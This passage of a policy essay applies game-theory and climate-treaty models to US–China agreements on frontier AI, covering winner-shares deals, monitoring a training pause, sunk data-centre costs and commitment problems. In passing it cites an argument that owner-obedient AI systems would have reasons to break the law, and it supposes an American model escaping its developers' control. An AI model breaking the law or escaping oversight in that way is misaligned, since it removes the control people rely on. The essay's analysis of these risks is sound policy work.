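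*Law-Following AI 3* is more pessimistic, arguing that AI systems that simply do what their owners want would have reasons to break the law, which would make promises about the time after AGI less credible. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an agreement to hold back development lasts only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

A deal could be worth signing without a guarantee that the other side will comply. Suppose a country that keeps its promise is certain to lose if the other cheats. With logarithmic utility and an even chance of winning without a deal, it should accept an equal split if it thinks the chance of being cheated is below 46%. A country with an 80% chance of winning should accept only if it thinks the chance of being cheated is below about 13%. The favourite therefore needs much better enforcement than the underdog, and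 the need grows as its lead widens.

### Deciding before anyone is wise enough

Another objection is that governments would be making enormous decisions before they understand them, and may later see that their reasoning was wrong from the start. Regret over the result alone would be no reason to forbid these agreements, since every bet has a loser. Russians faced a decision they poorly understood in the 1990s, when their government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most knew little about shares and were struggling with hyperinflation, and they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

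Forethought proposes several safeguards, mainly for private people who trade away future wealth:

- People might have to pass a test of whether they understand the deal.
- A court, or a future AI model that both sides accept, could cancel a deal if someone had clearly misjudged it, given what they could have known when they signed.
- The law could limit how much anyone may promise, for example to 10% of their eventual share.
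- Deals could cover who owns resources but not how they use them.

The author acknowledges that none of these is watertight and that they would also block some good deals.

Most of these would be hard to apply to the United States and China, since no court could cancel their deal and neither would agree to take a test. But capping the amount promised could work well. If the winner promised only a tenth of its 10,000 units, it would keep 9,000 and the loser would have about 1,000. At even odds, this promise would raise the value of each country's prospects from 100 units to about 3,000, more than half of what an equal split offers. Even a country with a 98% chance of winning would find the promise attractive, and the winner would gain less by breaking it than by breaking a promise to split equally.

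A deal between two governments would also affect people who have no part in it. Forethought's general case for such deals is that they improve the prospects of everyone who signs and hurt nobody else. But if the two countries divided the world's future resources, the other 190 or so would have good reason to object, even if a single winner would have treated them no better. Forethought's paper answers that two independent powers would at least preserve some diversity and choice, while a single ruler could impose one set of values on everyone. A reply posted under *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, an online summary of the paper, suggests that the two countries jointly build one superintelligent system that serves the common good, though they would then have to agree on what that is.

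### When nobody knows the size of the danger

Not knowing the size of a danger that all countries face can also help a treaty. It doesn't hide who will win, but it can change how many countries are willing to join. Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, showed this with a simple model of climate policy.

Each of N identical countries either pollutes or doesn't. A country that pollutes gains 1 and causes damage γ to every country, including itself. Since γ is below 1, a country acting alone always pollutes. But γ is above 1/N, so the total damage exceeds the gain, and the countries would be better off if they all stopped.

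Countries first decide whether to join a treaty. The members then choose together what is best for the group, while the others go on polluting. In a treaty with n members, each member's pollution does damage of γn to the group. The members therefore stop polluting only if γn is at least 1, which requires at least 1/γ members.

A treaty with more members than it needs doesn't last. If one country leaves, the others still find it worthwhile not to pollute, so the country that left gains 1 and suffers only γ in extra damage. The stable treaty has the smallest whole number of members that is at least 1/γ. If one country leaves a treaty of this size, the rest start polluting too, and the country that left loses at least as much as it gains.

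When the danger from pollution is greater, fewer countries are enough to make cutting it worthwhile, so fewer join the treaty. The treaty therefore falls furthest short of what full cooperation could achieve when the danger is greatest.

Suppose there are 20 countries, and γ is equally likely to be 0.1 (the mild case) or 0.5 (the severe case). If the countries learn γ before they join, the treaty has ten members in the mild case and two in the severe case. If they join and set their policies without knowing γ, they act on its average, 0.3, and four join. The total payoff to all countries is (N − n)(1 − Nγ), where N is the number of countries, n is the number of members, and zero is the payoff if nobody pollutes. Without learning, the expected payoff is 16 × (1 − 6) = −80. With learning, the payoff is −10 in the mild case and −162 in the severe case, which averages −86.

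| When countries join | Members if γ is 0.1 | Members if γ is 0.5 | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before they learn γ | 4 | 4 | −80 |
| After they learn γ | 10 | 2 | −86 |
| Before they learn γ, but they set emissions afterwards | 2 | 2 | −91 |
| No treaty | 0 | 0 | −100 |

Countries that learn the size of the danger before agreeing form larger treaties on average, with six members instead of four. But the extra members join when the danger is mild, and the treaty shrinks when the danger is severe. More information can never hurt a single decision-maker who is free to ignore it, but a group of countries can't ignore it together, because each will use it to decide whether to stay out.

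Countries do worst if they join early and then adjust their policies once they know how severe the danger is (γ). A ten-member treaty would collapse, because any member could leave knowing that the others would still cut pollution in the severe case. Only two members remain, and they pollute whenever the danger is mild. But Kolstad and Ulph show that a larger treaty can also survive if the mild case is likely enough, and countries may then do better than under either of the other arrangements.

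Joining early gains the countries 20 of a possible 100, and joining after they learn gains them 14. That difference is small compared with what they miss because most countries stay out.

### Risk aversion reverses the result

Kolstad and Ulph assumed that countries care only about their average payoff. Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus (2018), in *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements*, dropped this assumption and compared the same three arrangements for 500,000 randomly chosen combinations of the number of countries, the damage and the probabilities. Without risk aversion, joining and acting before learning was best in 87% of cases, and learning first was best in 11%. With the strongest risk aversion they tried, learning first was best in 92% of cases, and joining and acting before learning was best in 2%.

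Risk-averse countries worry most about the severe case, so if they have to decide without knowing γ, even a small group will cut pollution as a precaution. But this makes other members dispensable, so they leave. With strong risk aversion, the early treaty has about as many members as one formed when countries know the danger is severe. It does no better in the severe case, and in the mild case it has fewer members than a treaty formed when countries know the danger is mild.

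The result doesn't hold for every combination of numbers. In the 20-country example, strong risk aversion doesn't make learning first better. With γ at exactly 0.5, two members gain nothing by cutting pollution even in the severe case, so the early treaty keeps a third member. If the higher value of γ is 0.51 instead, two very risk-averse members will cut pollution without a third, and learning first becomes better. The percentages are shares of the combinations the researchers tried, so they don't give the probability that waiting is right for a particular treaty.

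Countries don't have to be extremely risk-averse for learning first to be the best choice. It was already best in 62% of cases when they were almost exactly as risk-averse as Forethought assumes. The same risk aversion therefore makes an early deal about sharing more attractive, but usually makes it better to wait before joining a treaty against a common danger.

Ulph and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may explain why countries took so long to reach a serious climate agreement, but the history is less clear. Kolstad records that President George W. Bush cited incomplete science when he rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, while the European Commission's delegation in Washington acknowledged the same uncertainty and called for urgent action. Both could have claimed to be avoiding risks, but they were worried about different ones.

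The model also makes waiting look better than it is. It covers a single period, so countries that learn before they join suffer no damage in the meantime and run no risk of losing the chance to agree. Ulph and colleagues point out that an earlier two-period model gave similar results, but the countries in that model were not risk-averse.

### When countries can adjust their efforts

The countries in Kolstad and Ulph's model either pollute fully or stop completely. Finus and Pintassilgo (2009), in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements*, let countries choose how much to cut, with each further cut costing more than the last. If countries are uncertain only about the size of a common danger, the stable treaty always has three members, whether or not countries learn that size. Learning still helps, because countries can cut more when the danger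 is severe and less when it is mild.

The result changes if countries know the total benefit but not who will receive it. With at least four countries and no side payments, they do best if they never learn how the benefits are distributed. They do worst if they learn before joining, because those that expect a small share stay out and only the two countries with the most to gain form a treaty. This supports Young's argument, even though the countries in the model don't mind risk.

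Side payments can remove this advantage of ignorance. If members can compensate those who gain little, learning first becomes the best arrangement with ten or more countries, because the countries whose pollution cuts are most useful now have a reason to join. With such payments, learning first is best with five or more countries if they are uncertain about both the size and the distribution of the benefits. In the later published version, Finus and Pintassilgo (2013) call the conditions under which the veil of uncertainty helps "rather the exception than the rule".

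### What carries over to AI

The argument about sharing applies most directly to AI. It concerns two rivals and requires only an uncertain winner, some fear of losing and a way to hold the winner to its promise. The argument is weakest on that last condition. Companies also own most of the leading models, so each government would first have to make sure it could deliver a share of what its companies earn.

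The climate models are of little use for analysing a treaty between the United States and China alone. With two countries, Kolstad and Ulph's γ has to be between 0.5 and 1, and the stable treaty has two members at any value in that range. Learning more about the danger therefore changes neither the membership nor the result. The number of members could change only in a wider agreement, such as one among 20 states that each have large data centres.

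Even there, the comparison may fail, because limits on frontier training don't add up the way emission cuts do. If any country outside the treaty could build a system that endangers everyone, the treaty would need every country capable of building one, whatever the size of the danger, so there would be no reason to expect fewer members when the danger is greater. In the models, every country also has the same beliefs about the danger, which is not true of AI today.

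A limit on frontier training can be stricter or looser, as in Finus and Pintassilgo's model, and governments could set it better if they knew more about the danger. This favours a treaty whose limits depend on later evidence. But governments can't count on learning about the danger without also learning who is ahead. If an American model escaped its developers' control, for example, Beijing would learn both that such systems are dangerous and that an American company has built one.

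The two countries could therefore negotiate how to share the winnings before they settle how strict a training limit should be. They don't need to agree on how dangerous AI is to promise that the winner will give the other a tenth, and this promise is easiest to make while both still think they might lose.

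## Sunk costs and positioning while talks are delayed

Countries that expect to negotiate later will prepare for the bargaining, and this can make the eventual treaty worse. Economists have mainly studied this problem in climate policy. After the 2009 Copenhagen summit ended without binding cuts, *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) modelled what governments would do while they waited for the next attempt.

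### Two periods and a fallback

The model has two regions and two periods. In the first period, each region sets its own policy, such as a pollution standard for cars or the number of clean power stations it builds. This choice has lasting effects, because emissions are expensive to cut later in a region with a lot of dirty equipment. In the second period, the regions negotiate how much each may emit, and one can pay the other as part of the deal.

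If the talks fail, each region emits as much as suits it and ignores the harm to the other. An agreement makes the two better off in total, and each gets what it would have had without one (its fallback) plus a share of the gain that depends on its bargaining power.

A region can get more from an agreement by worsening the other's fallback, which is what the other would have without one. Suppose each region would have 40 without an agreement, and together they would have 100 with one. The gain is 20, and with equal bargaining power each region ends up with 50. Suppose one region first takes a step that lowers its own payoff by 2, with or without an agreement, and lowers the other's fallback by 10. The fallbacks are then 38 and 30, and an agreement is worth 98 in total, so the gain is 30. The first region gets 38 + 15 = 53, and the other gets 45. If both regions take the step, each has a fallback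 of 28 and ends up with 48, which is less than the 50 each would have had if neither had taken it, although each did what was best for it given the other's choice.

A region with dirty power stations will pollute more if the talks fail, and this threat gets it better terms. Beccherle and Tirole call this the brinkmanship effect. It is strongest when the region has a lot of bargaining power and the other region suffers badly from pollution. It also applies to small countries because, although they have little bargaining power, almost all the damage from their pollution falls on others.

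Even without threats, regions would invest too little. What a region gets depends partly on how it would fare if the talks failed, so it chooses its equipment partly for that case. Without an agreement, it would pollute more and have less use for clean equipment, so it builds less of it than it would if it were sure of an agreement. Beccherle and Tirole (2011), the published version of the paper, calls this effort substitution. The effect is strongest for regions with little bargaining power.

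The "raising rival's cost" effect occurs when each extra tonne of pollution does more damage than the last. If one region is set to pollute heavily, further pollution becomes more harmful for everyone, so the other region would cut its own emissions even without an agreement. This improves the first region's outcome if talks fail.

### What delay does to later emissions

Beccherle and Tirole prove that even after regions reach a delayed agreement, their emissions are always higher than if they had agreed at the start.

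A late agreement can also lead to more pollution than no negotiation at all. Beccherle and Tirole show this with an example about clean equipment, and their cost functions let us quantify it. Suppose each of two identical countries has an industry that emits 100 units without cleanup. Each unit costs each country 0.4, whichever country emits it. Cleaning up the whole industry costs 50 in either period, and cleaning up half costs only a quarter as much because the easy work comes first.

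If the countries agree at the start, each cleans up 48% of its industry in the first period. If they negotiate only in the second period, effort substitution lowers this share by 8 percentage points and brinkmanship by another 12, which leaves 28%. Countries that never expect to negotiate clean up 32%. The table compares this case with one in which early clean-up costs a third as much. Total cost in the table includes clean-up and damage.

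| When the countries agree | Emissions per country | Total cost per country | Emissions if early clean-up is cheap | Total cost if early clean-up is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10.4 | 36.5 | 0 | 16.7 |
| In the second period | 14.4 | 38.5 | 3.2 | 19.4 |
| Never | 40.8 | 43.2 | 2.4 | 17.6 |

A late agreement is much better than none when early clean-up is at its normal price, but worse for both emissions and total cost when early clean-up is cheap. In the cheap case, countries that never expect to negotiate clean up 96% of their industry early, compared with 84% for countries that expect talks, and the treaty can't make up the difference. This happens only if early clean-up is so cheap that countries would do nearly all of it without a treaty. In some other versions of the model, countries choose the same early policies whether or not they expect to negotiate.

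Governments can also strengthen their positions by selling permits to pollute in future years. The companies that buy these permits then have an interest in weak limits, and a powerful industry may make its government negotiate for such limits. Beccherle and Tirole therefore suggest that countries that can't yet agree on an ambitious treaty should at least agree to restrict permit sales of this kind.

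### Paying for having invested

A country that invests early may also have to accept a worse deal. *Designing Climate Treaties*, a 2015 Belfer Center policy brief by the economist Bård Harstad, gives the example of Denmark. In 2008 some European leaders wanted concessions in climate talks because countries like Denmark already used more renewable energy and could cut emissions more easily. If negotiators regularly ask such countries for deeper cuts, other governments will see little reason to build wind farms before the next round. Economists call this the hold-up problem, in which parties invest too little because others will use the finished investment against them in later bargaining.

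*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) models countries that first invest in clean energy and then negotiate limits on emissions. The negotiators give every country the same total amount of energy, so a country that has built more clean capacity gets a smaller allowance for fossil fuels. Countries also expect the treaty to reduce the damage from climate change, which makes clean energy seem less urgent. They may then invest even less than they would without a treaty.

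A short agreement can leave every country worse off than no agreement. Suppose three countries would each ideally use 10 units of energy, and every coefficient in Harstad's one-period example is 1. Without a treaty, the countries together build 22 units of clean capacity and emit 2 units, so each uses 8 units of energy. If they expect to negotiate after investing, they build only 20 units in total. The treaty then cuts total emissions to 1 unit, but each country has only 7 units of energy. The loss of energy outweighs the gains from a better climate and lower spending on equipment.

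In this example, two countries do equally well with and without the short agreement, and three or more do worse with it. If some of the equipment lasts until the next round of talks, two countries also do worse. Harstad adds that the problem is more likely when technology is expensive or when others can copy it freely, although the technology's price makes no difference to the comparison in the one-period example.

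The countries can't easily avoid this by promising not to negotiate, because once they have invested, they all gain from an agreement. They can do better by agreeing on limits before they invest, and making those limits last long enough for each country to use its new equipment under them. A longer commitment encourages investment, but it also fixes terms for years when nobody can foresee the conditions.

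The hold-up problem mainly affects investments that take a long time to pay off. The economist Eichner finds that countries don't underinvest in clean technology that works quickly, and that the problem becomes irrelevant if this technology is cheap enough. For AI, this suggests that governments expecting talks might put off developing chips with built-in monitoring, which takes years, but not software that they could write in a few weeks.

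### When unequal countries prefer to wait

*The Timing of Climate Agreements under Multiple Externalities* (Schmidt and Strausz, 2011) compares early and late agreements between two countries that can learn from each other's research. In an early agreement, the countries set emission cuts first and then decide how much research to do. In a late one, they do the research first. They can't pay each other in either case.

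Early agreement encourages research, because a country that has promised large cuts wants to make them cheaper. In one example with identical countries, each does 0.72 units of research after an early agreement, 0.5 before a late one and 0.375 if they never cooperate. The total benefit is 1.73 with an early agreement, 1.5 with a late one and 0.84 with none.

But the early agreement can fail if one country cares slightly less about climate change than the other. Suppose one country values each unit of emission cuts at 1.1 and the other at 0.9. With an early agreement, they do equal amounts of research and make equal cuts. With a late agreement, the keener country does 0.6 units of research and the other does 0.4, and both make smaller cuts. The less keen country gets 0.64 from the late agreement and 0.52 from the early one, so it refuses to sign early, even though waiting lowers the total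 benefit from 1.73 to 1.48. In this example, it would refuse if the two valuations were more than about 5% above and below the average.

The more eager country could solve this by paying the other to sign early, but payments aren't possible in the model. The United States and China could trade things other than money. For example, the United States could relax its restrictions on chips in return for an early agreement on inspections.

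Very unequal countries can still agree early if each has something the other needs. In one version of the model, the first country's emission cuts help only the second, and the second country's research helps only the first. An early agreement can work if the two benefits are of similar size, whereas a late one always fails. But Schmidt and Strausz give another example in which waiting is better for the two countries together. One country benefits from the other's cuts and can make them cheaper through research. It does the research before a late agreement because it hopes for larger cuts, but it has no reason to do so once an early agreement has fixed their size.

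### Does building compute strengthen a country's hand?

These results come from climate models, and applying them to AI requires an analogy. Data centres would correspond to dirty power stations, because a country with many data centres gives up more by limiting frontier training. Safety research and inspection equipment would correspond to clean technology, because they make limits easier to accept. If the analogy holds, countries that expect to negotiate later will build too much compute and do too little safety research.

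Some American analysts recommend using the wait to gain bargaining power. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the United States should extend its lead over China, partly for leverage in international negotiations. They also recommend faster work on verification, which would make an agreement easier.

The American lead in compute is already large. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose from 60–63% in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *Chart of the Week*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that used Epoch's figures.

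China's industry is unlikely to close this gap soon. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as its American competitor Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China, with the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and other evidence that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much.

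It is less clear how much bargaining power this lead gives the United States. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much compute as China, but the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. If China can follow that closely with so much less compute, an American threat to build even more may not frighten it much. But the lead could matter more if AI systems take over most AI research, since the country with more chips could run more of those systems.

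The United States also has leverage because it can decide how much of the gap to keep. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Washington could offer chips in return for limits on training, but it couldn't take them back if China later broke the deal, and an offer of H200s would be worth little if Chinese firms kept ordering as few as they do now.

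Building compute is a threat only if the other side fears what will happen if talks fail. In Beccherle and Tirole's model, brinkmanship works best against a region that suffers badly from pollution. Similarly, a government that greatly fears losing control of AI would give up more to stop a rival's training runs, while one that thinks AI is mostly good would give up little. But a country that builds dangerous systems also endangers itself, so the failure of talks may become worse for it too.

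The analogy fails in at least one important way. In the climate model, a region that pollutes more can lead the other to pollute less, but a country that sees its rival building data centres is more likely to build more of its own. Neither country might then be in a better bargaining position than before, like the regions in the first example that both took the costly step.

AI investment also brings profits and power without any negotiations. The United States would want advanced AI for its economy and armed forces even with no treaty in prospect. A rise in spending is therefore poor evidence that a government is preparing to bargain, and a treaty signed today wouldn't necessarily stop the construction.

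Governments also don't make most of the investment decisions. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. These companies buy chips to earn money, not to improve Washington's terms in a negotiation with Beijing. Governments can still influence them, for instance by speeding up permits for power stations or restricting exports. The model's predictions apply better to these government decisions than to the companies' total spending.

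Governments could reduce the incentive to build data centres for bargaining purposes by basing any future limits on the compute that existed at an earlier date. New data centres would then not increase a country's allowance. The Kyoto Protocol did something similar by measuring most countries' cuts against their emissions in 1990, seven years before its adoption. But China would have good reason to reject a date that made the American lead permanent.

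### What companies have already built

People often continue with a project because they have already spent a lot on it, even when they would do better to stop. This is the sunk-cost fallacy. In a 1985 experiment by the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, people who paid full price for theatre season tickets went to more plays in the first half of the season than people who were randomly given a discount. Both groups had tickets to the same plays, and nobody could get their money back by going.

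A government would make the same mistake if it rejected a treaty because its companies had already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. But past spending can also give it a sound reason to reject the treaty. Suppose a training programme is worth 60 to a country and requires spending 50 on a data centre and 10 on electricity and staff. Before construction starts, the country would lose nothing from a ban on the programme, because it would spend 60 to gain 60. Once it has built the data centre, a ban would leave it 50 worse off, because it would lose the 60 and save only 10.

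The country should ignore the 50 it has already spent and weigh the benefits it can still get against the cost of continuing, which is only another 10. If the programme turns out to be worth 5, the country should abandon it, however much the data centre cost.

This effect could be very large in AI. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year. That annual total is about three times what they spent two years earlier, and most of it is for AI, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. By comparison, Huawei's entire Horinger site cost about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

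The same four companies and Oracle have also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. About $1.3 trillion is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases, though some of this is unrelated to data centres. Meta alone has committed more than $800 billion, slightly less than half of it for data centre leases that haven't started yet and run for up to 30 years. A company that has signed such a lease may have to pay the rent even if a treaty prevents it from using the building as planned.

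Each new data centre also gives more people a reason to oppose limits. Landlords, lenders, power companies and towns that rely on its tax revenue would lose money if it closed. They resemble the companies that hold pollution permits in Beccherle and Tirole's model, because in both cases promises that private companies have already bought or sold may make a limit harder for a government to accept.

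A limit on frontier training wouldn't leave all these machines idle, however, because companies could still use them to run existing models or rent them to customers. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. A treaty that allowed other uses would therefore meet less resistance than one that closed data centres, although investors who expected demand from better models might still lose money.

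Some investors might welcome a limit. Five large technology companies spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations earned, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. In a November Bank of America survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the big data centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to invest more. A company that spends mainly because its rivals do could save money if a limit applied to all of them.

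Chips also lose value within a few years as better ones appear. If companies stopped buying them, this reason to oppose limits would fade. But while spending keeps growing, each year of delay adds more value in new data centres than the old ones lose.

### Using sunk costs to keep members in

Sunk costs can make a treaty last if members have paid for something they would lose by leaving. The economist Oliver Williamson compared such investments to hostages, which rulers once exchanged to guarantee their promises. A shared data centre could work the same way.

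Suppose a country can pay 40 for a share in a data centre, which it expects to give it computing time worth 60, on the condition that it limits its own training. It will join only if the limit costs it less than 20. Once it has paid, it will stay as long as the limit costs it less than 60, provided that leaving means forfeiting its share. A new government that thinks the limit costs the country 30 will therefore stay in an arrangement it would never have joined.

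Once the country has paid, the other members could demand limits that cost it almost 60 without driving it out. A cautious government would foresee this and invest less or stay away, which is the hold-up problem again. Members could reduce the risk by requiring everyone's consent to new obligations, although that would make it harder to tighten a limit that proved too weak.

What a country has spent helps keep it in the agreement only if it would lose something by leaving. If it could take its chips home or sell its share at full price, the data centre would not keep it from leaving. The amount it would lose also shrinks as the machines age. In the example, if the computing time is worth 15 a year for four years, the country has only 15 left to lose at the start of the last year. To make the arrangement last, members would have to replace some of the chips regularly instead of buying them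 all at once.

Inspection equipment gives countries less reason to stay in a treaty than shared compute does. Once two countries have installed cameras and seals in each other's data centres and trained inspectors, they can continue inspections cheaply. But the equipment has little use outside the treaty, so a country that leaves mainly loses the ability to monitor the other. That loss may be enough to stop a government from leaving if it fears a secret training run, but not if it is planning one itself.

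### Who hosts the machines

A shared data centre has to be in some country, whose government controls the electricity supply, the courts and the police. That government can delay repairs, refuse visas to foreign engineers or seize the machines. The other members can't easily move thousands of chips without the host's permission. The host also has less to lose from a dispute because it may be able to keep using the machines alone.

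Iran had very little control over a uranium enrichment plant that it helped fund in France. In the 1970s, under the Shah, it lent $1 billion towards the plant, Eurodif, and acquired a right to a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution, the new government withdrew from the arrangement and later demanded its uranium, which France refused to deliver. The two governments settled the financial dispute in 1991, but Iran did not receive enriched uranium from the plant.

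A country that rents computing power abroad faces a similar risk. In November, the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips without having to recover any hardware from China.

The United States and China could each host a data centre that both use, so that each would lose something by shutting the other out. This works only if the two sites are of similar value, and Washington would worry that Beijing might keep the American chips. They could instead choose a neutral country, but its government would then have leverage over both. The members could also design the system to run only with digital keys from several countries. A host that seized the building could then use the chips only if it found a way around the digital locks.

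Members have the most influence over these arrangements before they pay, so they should settle the location, the division of computing time and the rules for removing equipment before construction begins. Once the machines are running in one country, its government has little reason to agree to anything that would weaken its control.

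## Why the period in which an agreement can work may be short

An agreement to limit frontier training can work only while governments want it, can check that others comply, and would not gain by breaking it. These conditions change at different speeds. An accident can change what a president wants within a week, but engineers need years to develop inspection equipment, and the balance between two countries depends on how fast each builds chips and models.

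If each condition held half the time, independently of the others, all three would hold together an eighth of the time. If governments had a verification system ready in advance, only the other two conditions would have to coincide, which would happen a quarter of the time. But the conditions affect each other. For example, an accident that makes both governments want a treaty may also reveal that one of them is far ahead.

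### When power is shifting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later be able to gain by breaking it. A state that is growing stronger can promise to keep its demands moderate, but its rival can't hold it to that promise and may prefer to fight while the rival still has a good chance of winning.

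Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that this happens when power shifts greatly in a short time. Suppose two countries divide 100 units this year and another 100 next year. Country A has an 80% chance of winning a conflict today but will have only a 30% chance next year. The winner takes everything from then on, and each country loses 10 units by fighting. If A fights now, it can expect 150 units (80% of 200, minus 10).

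Even if B gives A all 100 units this year, A needs another 50 next year to do as well as it would by fighting now. B would be happy to promise 55, because it would then keep 45 instead of the 30 it can expect from a fight. But next year A will be weak, and B will have no reason to give it more than about 30. A therefore fights, and the two countries lose a combined 20 units. If A's chance of winning were going to fall only to 60%, A could get about 60 next year without relying on a promise, and a peaceful deal would be possible.

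Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that states are more likely to keep an agreement if they expect to benefit from it for a long time, but that the longer it will last, the more each can gain by holding out for better terms. A durable AI treaty might therefore be easier to enforce but slower to negotiate, while the balance of power continues to shift.

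With AI, the equivalent of fighting could be an all-out race or an attack on a rival's data centres. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on how far power could shift. Karl Mueller, a contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a rival's breakthrough could provoke an attack even if the breakthrough is technically impossible. Fearon, another contributor, argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or protect itself against them. If he is right, the country that lost the race would still have something to bargain with, and the commitment problem would be less severe than in a race for total dominance.

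### How long could a pause last?

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* applies this kind of reasoning to a pause in AI development. It uses the same 18-month scenario as Gan's work on risk ceilings. Two countries, one six months behind the other, agree to stop making their models more capable while they continue safety research.

The country that is behind advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which at first account for 81% of its progress. As the gap closes, it has less to learn from the leader, so if the leader alone stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up instead of six.

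In a joint pause, those 12 months are the time the leader has to discover and respond to a secret advance. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. A follower that started cheating after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would catch up in 5.7 months. The visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same throughout, so it is a misleading measure of how safe the leader is.

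Gan then assigns each country four payoffs, based on illustrative values for survival, control over AI, costs and the risk of catastrophe. A country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country would do better by advancing, whether the other paused or advanced.

If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and both get 1.0. A country therefore has no reason to cheat if the other has at least a 32% chance of catching it in time, since cheating would then yield an average of at most about 2.5 (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2), which is what the country gets by keeping to the pause. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32%, which costs more. Neither country will spend more on monitoring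 than the 1.5 it gains from a pause. At the cost Gan assumes, monitoring spending reaches this limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the time to respond has fallen to 6.9 months.

| Version of the example | Month until which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The other country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
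| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race, not 50% | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

Verified safety research helps by making the pause safer. In the example, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during a pause from 10% to 6.8%. Each country then has less to gain by cheating and is willing to pay more for monitoring.

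A follower that starts six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. A pause could then work only if monitoring were cheaper. By contrast, evenly matched countries have the most to gain from a deal to share the winnings of AI. The United States and China are far from equal in compute today, but large exports of American chips to China would bring them closer.

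The pause may also need time to become stable. The payoffs are based on lower risks than the scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With risks that high, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter the rival. After about six months of safety research, a race is less dangerous and the threat becomes credible, so the pause can hold from about month 6 to month 10.

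These dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. The model also includes the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. It treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive, although in the main example the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first once the pause ended. The finding that the time to respond shrinks is more robust, because it follows from the growth of compute. A treaty that also limited the number of new chips could slow this down.

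The period in which an agreement can work starts when the pause begins, so its shortness isn't in itself a reason to sign this year instead of next. It matters more for plans that rely on a long pause. The AI Futures Project, for example, has proposed that the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and then pause from 2035 to 2040. Under Gan's original assumptions, a pause would become unstable in less than a third of that time.

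### Does the fear of catastrophe stop a race?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, a worse possible disaster does not make governments more likely to hold back. In Tan's model, two rival countries decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the first country wins a prize V while the other gets nothing. Otherwise, a disaster occurs and each country loses D.

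The first country can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the second can expect −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same for both, so a country should go first whenever πV is greater than I, regardless of D.

Suppose the system is safe with 80% probability, deployment costs 10, the prize is 20 and a disaster would cost 100. A country that goes first can expect 16 − 20 − 10 = −14, while one that goes second can expect −20. A country therefore deploys, even though it expects a loss. If a disaster would cost 1,000, the expected payoffs are −194 and −200, and it still deploys. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 12.5 to 37.5 when a disaster costs 100, and from 12.5 to about 263 when it costs 1,000.

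But this calculation leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys, which would give each country 0 instead of −14. If an agreement makes this possible, the size of the disaster matters again to a country that expects its rival to hold back. In this example, the country would gain 2 by breaking the agreement and deploying alone if a disaster cost 20, but it would lose by doing so if a disaster cost more than 30.

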